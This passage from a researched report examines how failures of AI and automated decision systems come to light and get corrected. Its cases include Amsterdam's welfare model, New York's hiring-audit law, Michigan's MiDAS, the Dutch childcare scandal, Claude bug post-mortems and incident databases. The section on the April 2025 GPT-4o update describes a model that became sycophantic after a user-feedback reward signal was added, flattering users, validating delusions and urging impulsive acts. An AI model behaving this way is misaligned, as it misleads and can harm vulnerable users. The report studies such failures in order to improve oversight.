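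Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags partly to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", but the city's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess, but not obviously the reversed bias, which nobody has fully explained. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not check whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

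*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports on an investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city had already found the bias by having investigators check the flagged applications and counting the mistakes in each group. If it had relied on the test with old applications, it would have put the model into full use believing the problem was solved.

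### One violation or seventeen

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In January 2024, the department said it had received no complaints, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

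Some employers may have been breaking the law despite the absence of complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had examined the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

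| | City department | State auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reviewed | 32 | The same 32 |
| Problems identified | 1 | At least 17 potential violations |

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has established how many of the 17 broke the law. But a large part of the difference between the state auditors' findings and the department's probably came from how carefully each looked. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

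Complaints were unlikely to reveal such problems. A rejected candidate may know that an employer used a hiring tool, but has little way to tell whether the auditor was independent or had suitable data. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) concludes that violations are often found only through structured reviews.

Even people who tried to complain may not have gotten through. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints on record is therefore weak evidence of how many people tried to make one.

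Both reviews also left out employers that had posted nothing, because researchers had found the 32 companies through their published audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies after a search of more than a year, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Many of the others may have had no duty to publish. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule people. Employers judge this for themselves, so outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the law, a situation *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance".

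The audits that employers publish can also miss bias. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just meets the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that US regulators use. But if another 50 men and 50 women applied without stating their sex, the audit would leave them out. If the tool selected 25 of those men and 10 of those women, the women's ratio across all applicants would be (50/150) / (75/150) = 0.67.

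Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find and concluded that, after accounting for this kind of missing data, many tools could break the four-fifths rule. Some audits also used test data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the result it publishes is bad, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of bias audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Its position may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff, a new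 research and analytics division, and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions.

### Looking for flaws in chatbots

Outside auditors can start testing a public chatbot much more easily than a decision system, because anyone can send it questions. They can repeat a question a thousand times or change one detail, and they can often check the answers themselves. They can't see how often real users ask that question or what happens to those users afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators of the leading models had the same access as ordinary users.

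A few outside assessors have had more access. For instance, the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems. But Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments mostly examine what models can do and, increasingly, tendencies such as deceiving people. Auditors pay less attention to the product built around the model and to how companies make safety decisions.

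Companies can also invite the public to look for flaws, for example through bug bounty programmes, which are common in computer security and pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for such reports and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI.

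The policies also covered some kinds of flaw more often than others. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned the content of a model's output. Companies may exclude hallucination because they can fix a data leak but can't promise that a chatbot will never be wrong. Outsiders therefore have little financial reason to look for plausible falsehoods, which users also seldom catch.

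Someone who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. The same manipulation can work on several companies' models, but companies don't normally pass reports on to their competitors. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers argued that reporting was complicated and that organisations' reporting processes were incompatible. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven questions to 53. A short form omits details the company needs, such as which version of a model produced the answer, while a long one discourages people from reporting.

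After consulting 49 experts, Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace this repeated work. It accepts any flaw, whether or not anyone has suffered harm, and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? (If so, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be illegal.)

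The answers determine which further questions appear, and only six fields are required. The person can then send the same report to several developers, security agencies and databases, or keep it private. Some of these organisations have committed to accepting reports this way, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Like pooled complaints, the form depends on someone noticing the flaw first.

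### Timing, access and follow-up

An audit describes a system at one time, and the description can soon become wrong, as it did with Amsterdam's model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI product can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update their systems without letting outside assessors test them again. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. New York's law allows a year between bias audits. Some employers also posted each new audit at the old one's web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the earlier version couldn't compare the two.

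The organisation under audit often controls what the auditors see. Assessments of leading AI models are voluntary and are usually done under confidential contracts that let the developer influence their timing, scope and publication. An assessor who depends on a company for access, and perhaps for money, has a reason not to upset it. Gerchick and colleagues also warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or the model that gives the most flattering result.

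Auditors can still have doubts when an operator cooperates. Amsterdam answered Lighthouse Reports' records request at once, although the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. But data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers but could not rule it out. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

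Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but this is not yet technically possible. Auditors who don't need the company's permission, such as those who send paired test inputs to a public chatbot, don't have to rely on its word, but they see much less.

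Finally, someone has to act on the findings. The developer of the health-risk score worked with its critics on a new target, and Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check. But in August 2026 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on the city's use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

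## How individual failures came to light

A real failure usually involves several of these channels, and a warning may come through one of them long before anybody acts on it. Five failures are documented well enough to trace from beginning to end. Three affected ChatGPT or Claude, and the companies described them in post-mortems, which are engineers' accounts of what went wrong. The other two involved government systems that wrongly accused people of benefit fraud, and were examined by courts, auditors and a parliamentary inquiry.

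### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who chatted with the model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh this vague impression against favourable test results, and it decided to release the update.

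OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether replies are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

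honest reply: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering reply: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w.

Training favours the flattering reply over the honest one once the weight w is greater than one third, so a developer who made a modest change, such as raising w from 0.3 to 0.4, could get a very different model. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it also measured whether users liked the replies.

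OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past chats, and the company did not work out how much each change contributed.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The failure therefore took about three days to detect.

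A *New York Times* investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a less flattering account of the decision. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, users returned more often to a version labelled "HH" internally, and managers released it even though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's post-mortem, however, states that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, the company knew about the fault before the release, and the failure lay more in the decision to release it than in detection.

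The three days also cover only the sudden part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from March that, according to The Decoder, also had sycophancy issues. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. These people were not complaining, and, as in the experiments on sycophancy, those most affected may have been the least likely to object.

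### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

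| Bug | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| A server setting corrupted some of the output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler, which translates programs for a particular chip, mishandled the choice of the next word | Mainly Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks from late August |

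The first bug initially affected few requests. Its impact grew from 29 August, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports.

That growth helps explain why the early complaints did not stand out. Suppose 1% of conversations normally lead to a complaint, and a bug raises the rate to 10% in the conversations it affects. If it affects one conversation in 100, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.09%, which could easily be normal daily variation. If it affects 16 in 100, the overall rate rises to 2.44%.

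The bugs were also hard to tell apart, because each produced different symptoms on different hardware and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. In late August, two users could have had different problems while a third had none.

Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect the decline. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final answer would count such a recovery as a success, even though the user saw the mistake and lost time.

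Privacy rules then slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read people's conversations with Claude, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. A social media complaint without an example could therefore warn engineers of a problem, but submitted feedback also gave them permission to read the conversation where it occurred.

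Tools such as Clio, which summarises conversations so that staff need not read them, may not be enough for an engineer trying to reproduce a bug, who usually needs the exact request and output. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and ways to investigate users' reports without sacrificing privacy.

Companies can also find some faults without using anyone's conversations. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that one piece of software does what it should. A company could, for instance, regularly send the same invented request to each kind of chip and compare the results.

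Anthropic fixed the first bug by 4 September, a month after it began, and had remedies in place for all three by 12 September. In its incident log, it thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped it isolate the bugs.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, users of Anthropic's coding agent had a similar experience. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in the product built around the models, which had not themselves changed.

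| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long Claude reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The first was a deliberate choice to lower Claude Code's default reasoning setting. Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and in Anthropic's tests the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default. This could have been mistaken for approval, since anyone could change the setting with one command, but Anthropic eventually acted on the explicit complaints.

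The second was an ordinary mistake. If a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working without memory of why it had started. Users saw Claude repeat itself and make odd choices.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, whose version of the program differed from the public one. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

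The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

A drop that small is hard to detect. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of the tasks in a test, and the developer compares two independent runs of 500 tasks. The difference has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. Each run would need about 1,400 tasks for a fall of that size to equal two standard errors. In Anthropic's evaluation, the drop appeared in both models the company tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

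Because the changes came at different times and affected different people, the complaints seemed inconsistent. Someone who had chosen the higher reasoning setting would not have noticed the first change, and the bug affected only sessions that had been left idle. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was active. Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation or reproduce the faults. According to LeadDev, a publication for software managers, users meanwhile assumed the problem was their own.

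Some users investigated on their own. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,000 actions by the agent, and the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) thinks that this and similar work by users forced Anthropic to act. Anthropic did not name her, but it credited people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

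On 1 October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by claimants. It could flag a case, send a questionnaire, decide that the person had committed fraud, and seize tax refunds or wages without anyone at the agency reading the file. A contractor had recommended automation partly because the agency's staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud.

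MiDAS applied fixed rules that people had written. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes them as "logic trees", chains of if-then steps. When an employer reported a worker's pay for a whole quarter without saying which weeks it covered, one rule spread the pay evenly over all 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would assume they had earned $500 in each of those eight weeks and concealed it.

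The questionnaire asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and listed reasons they might have believed they were entitled to benefits. The rules treated people as guilty if they chose "I needed the money" or said that somebody else had filed the claim for them, even if they denied any intent. The same applied if they did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the cases it reviewed had been decided against people because they did not reply.

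Many of them may never have seen the questions. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so it wrote to people who had stopped claiming long before. The emails told people to check their online accounts but didn't mention fraud, and the agency kept sending letters to addresses that had returned earlier ones. People then had 30 days to appeal. The penalty was usually four times the disputed sum. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She said she had not known of the accusation, although the court noted that someone had opened her online account 22 times in the year before the decision.

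The first clear warnings came from judges who heard appeals. On 29 April 2014, less than seven months after the launch, one judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS for a fraud finding against a landscaping worker who had correctly reported leaving his job. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a republished *Detroit Free Press* article, describes several such rulings. In one case from January 2015, the agency had received and scanned a form the claimant faxed, but MiDAS could not read scanned documents. Each ruling decided a single case, and the agency kept the system running.

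By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a hearing. When judges heard fraud cases, they upheld the agency's finding only 8% of the time, according to an audit summarised in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Claimants sued state officials in April 2015. The agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases that August, after 22 months.

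Even later, in December 2016, the public learned that the agency had reviewed 22,427 of the cases and reversed its findings in 93% of them. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, then demanded a review of the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the complete results.

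| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then passed to staff, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | Not part of the review |

This is a rare case in which someone later checked the decisions that nobody had appealed. By the agency's count, appeals had resolved only about 7% of the cases. If 92% of those went against the agency, someone with only the appeal records could have concluded only that between 6.7% and 99.4% of all the findings were wrong. The review showed that about 70% of the unappealed findings were wrong, so most people who had not appealed had grounds to do so.

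The agency maintained, however, that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The finding of fraud was wrong in those cases, though some of the debt may have been real. The rules on evidence also affected the number of reversals, because the reviewers reversed every finding that rested only on a failure to reply.

Staff did not reliably correct the computer either. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals to spreading wages over a quarter. Staff often applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, so they made the same mistake. The lower reversal rate in their cases may reflect some human judgement, but the computer may also have passed them a different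 kind of case.

The review covered 49,910 people. By 2019, the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). Refunds did not undo all the harm, which included lost homes, repossessed cars and bankruptcies (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). In January 2024, more than ten years after the system's launch, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people.

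### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it demanded that parents repay large sums because of small mistakes, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The main official account is the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

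After introducing a new computer system in 2011, the authority used a machine-learning "risk-classification model" to select suspicious applications. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. Staff then examined the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents. In 2020 the Dutch data protection agency found that the model had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018, because one indicator used applicants' nationality.

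People had set the rules that made a check disastrous for families. Under the "all or nothing" approach, which the authority adopted in 2009, a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution could cost them the allowance for the whole year. If a family received €10,000 towards childcare but paid only €1,500 of its own €2,000 share, the authority could demand back all €10,000, even though the childcare provider already had the money. The state's own lawyer had thought a proportionate reduction was possible and had called the strict approach only "arguable".

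From 2013, the authority could also stop payments to all the parents who used a childcare provider if a special team suspected the provider of fraud, before investigating any of the parents. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, in which 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent, but they had no data to support those figures.

Finally, officials labelled some parents as having acted with malice or gross negligence. These parents could not get a repayment plan that suited their income and had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, or about €417 a month in the example. The authority gave this label to about 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019. A random check later found the label unjustified in 94% of cases.

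The 94% may include parents who had made mistakes, because the check applied present-day criteria and also counted a label as unjustified if officials had failed to record a proper reason or tell the parents what it was. The number of victims is uncertain too. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) describes a newspaper investigation in which people close to the compensation scheme said it had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. Counting everyone who received compensation would therefore exaggerate the harm, but counting only parents with the label would leave out those who lost an allowance without it.

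Warnings began in late 2012, when officials advised the responsible minister not to reclaim every year's allowance in one case, because of the consequences for the parents. They changed their advice after the country's highest administrative court let full repayment stand. Parents and their supporters wrote to another minister in 2013 and 2014. In March 2017, a specialist inside the tax authority recommended compensating the parents in a case known as CAF 11, but managers did not follow this advice.

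The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, made that case public in August 2017. His report on 232 families found the authority's treatment of them disproportionately harsh. A month later, parliament asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily. A minister answered for the government that there was no evidence they had, and later called that answer idiotic.

Ministers continued to treat CAF 11 as an exception until 2019. That June, after questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, the responsible minister realised that the authority had wrongly regarded these parents as potential fraudsters. The court abandoned the "all or nothing" approach in October, ten years after it began, and the government began compensating the CAF 11 parents before the end of the year.

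### Why some corrections took days and others years

| Failure | Start | First known warning | Correction | Start to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Expert testers, before release | 27 to 29 April 2025 | 3 to 5 days |
| Claude infrastructure bugs | 5 August 2025 | Users, early August 2025 | By 12 September 2025 | About 5 weeks |
| Claude Code changes | 4 March 2026 | Users, March 2026 | 7 to 20 April 2026 | 4 to 34 days for each change |
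| MiDAS | 1 October 2013 | Appeal judges, April 2014 | August 2015 | 22 months |
| Dutch "all or nothing" rule | 2009 | Officials, by late 2012 | October 2019 | 10 years |

One explanation is that chatbot users share a fault and can discuss it in public, while people accused of fraud are alone and already under suspicion. Much of the evidence fits this. A fault in Claude Code reached thousands of developers, who could compare their own logs. Michigan's claimants each received a confusing notice about their own case, or no notice at all. MiDAS recorded a fraud when a claimant did not respond, whereas a chatbot user's silence only means that the company receives one less complaint.

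But isolation does not explain the whole delay, because most of it came after the first warning. Judges identified faults in MiDAS within seven months, and the agency let it decide cases for another 15 months. In the Netherlands, roughly seven of the ten years passed after officials first raised concerns about the consequences. Isolation may still have weakened those warnings, because a ruling on one landscaper or a letter about one childcare provider looked like a single unfortunate case.

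The Dutch parents were not always isolated either. In the group cases, the authority stopped payments to everyone at the same provider, so hundreds of families had the same problem at the same time and could have known one another. But they lacked credibility and still waited years. The inquiry found that case workers thought it improbable that these parents had acted in good faith, and ministers received the warnings as reports about fraud. Developers who say that Claude has become forgetful are not suspected of acting in bad faith.

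The operators' interests also differed. A company can lose paying customers if its product gets worse. The Dutch authority, by contrast, received €25 million for additional checks and was expected to recover that amount every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. A high number of fraud findings would have looked like success, though neither case proves that officials ignored errors for the sake of money.

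Companies can also reverse a change more easily than governments can. OpenAI restored an older model in about a day. Dutch officials believed they would need a new law to change the strict rule because the courts had approved it, partly in cases the tax authority had brought for that purpose.

The three company failures were also easier to notice because each involved a sudden change, so users could compare the product with the one they had used the week before. Someone who applies for unemployment benefits once has no earlier experience of MiDAS to compare. Users and the company were also slow to recognise chatbot faults that were gradual or had been there for some time, such as the sycophancy in the March version of GPT-4o. "OpenAI did not see the scale" of the disturbing conversations, according to the *New York Times* passage in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost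 Touch with Reality*.

Public complaint and a presumption of good faith therefore seem to shorten the delay, but these five cases cannot show by how much. The cases are also a skewed selection, because companies choose which failures to explain and have more reason to write about a fault that many people noticed and engineers have already fixed. Anthropic said in its 2025 post-mortem that it does not typically share so much technical detail. The public-sector failures became famous because they lasted so long and hurt so many people, and a bad rule that an agency corrected within a week would not lead to a parliamentary inquiry.

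An outside inquiry has the advantage that the operator does not write the account, but it still depends on the operator's records. The Dutch committee could demand documents, but some arrived late or incomplete. The day after the committee's last public hearing, the government sent parliament a memo from February 2016 with a proposal to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. Every parent who owed more than €3,000 would be labelled malicious and grossly negligent, without any check.

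## Incident databases and mandatory reports

Five well-documented cases can't show which failures are typical. Larger collections of incidents might, but their contents depend on who reports an event and why. Public databases rely mainly on journalists and volunteers, while some laws require companies to report certain events to a regulator.

### How events get into a public database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of alleged harms and near-harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to include. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead uses language models to find incidents in the news. It also collects "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm.

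The counts below come from the OECD's page, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

| Collection | How events enter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions, which editors check | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 |
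| AIAAIC | Submissions | 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Language models sort news stories | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026; about 18,935 in total by mid-November |

The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026, although the highest number need not equal the number of entries.

The OECD's total is larger partly because its monitor counts more kinds of events. In November 2026 it listed a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs as an incident, and a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years as a hazard. It also groups articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news a month later can become a second entry.

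The AIID depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them sent in news stories they had come across. Atherton, one of the database's editors, writes in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that election coverage led him to search for older reports from Kosovo. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 were about that country, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching. Incidents can also take years to appear, since the same batch included a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023.

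Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

An event enters the database only if it passes all six filters, so the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose a shocking chatbot answer has an 80% chance of passing each filter and a wrongful loan refusal has a 30% chance. Out of 1,000 of each, about 262 chatbot answers would enter the database, but probably no more than one or two loan refusals. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces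 the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

The entries fit this account. Atherton put 27 of the 148 new incidents under scams and impersonation, 8 under public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions, and 5 under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. MIT, which classifies the AIID's entries with a language model, attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. A fake video of a politician is public from the start and makes a good news story, so these systems' share of reported incidents doesn't measure their share of all harm from AI.

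Slow harms are also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. Every incident in the study came through a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none included a child's own account.

### Who found the incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examined how 480 incidents in the AI Incident Database came to light. Organisations' own monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456.

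Companies seldom publicise a fault that they find and fix themselves, so their monitoring may catch more than 5% of failures. Post-mortems such as Anthropic's are exceptions. Suppose monitoring catches 600 of 1,000 faults and outsiders find the other 400. If companies publicise 1% of the faults they caught and the press reports 30% of the others, the public record will contain 6 faults found by monitoring and 120 found by outsiders. Monitoring would then appear to have found about 5% of the faults, although it found 60%.

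A company's internal records can give a very different picture from public incident databases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which automatic monitors reported most incidents, but people still reported 38.3%. This figure is not directly comparable with those from public databases, because cloud incidents include technical faults that newspapers would be unlikely to report.

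*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* also rated how well the handling of each incident fitted the EU AI Act. It judged 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the others. The gap is weak evidence that monitoring improves the response, because an organisation that found its own fault has shown that it monitors its system, and those that disclose such faults publicly may be unusually well run.

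### How many failures were silent

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to count how often failures set off no alarm. The title refers to when a system is failing but every measure its operator uses looks normal. In one example, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and nothing in his review distinguished them from real ones.

Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, company post-mortems and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed the problem.

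| Kind of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0 |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Change in the model's behaviour over time | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |

The pattern is plausible, because ordinary software alarms detect a server that stops responding but not a well-written falsehood. The 53% is much less reliable. All five evaluation failures are silent by definition, since that category covers cases where the measuring system was broken. Without them, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also selected the 36 incidents by hand, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

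Bajaj also labelled all the incidents alone. An outside engineer classified 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj every time, but the agreement covered only the kind of failure, not whether it was silent. The detection times raise further doubts, because Bajaj defines silent failures as ones that people discover weeks to months later, yet gives a median detection time of 72 hours for the 36 incidents. If more than half had gone unnoticed for weeks, the median should be weeks too.

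One case Bajaj discusses, the failure of the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, is not an AI failure in the usual sense. Horizon produced false shortfalls that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. Removing this case would hardly change the percentage, but including it makes the result harder to apply to AI. The 53% excludes the 14 invented composite cases in the data set.

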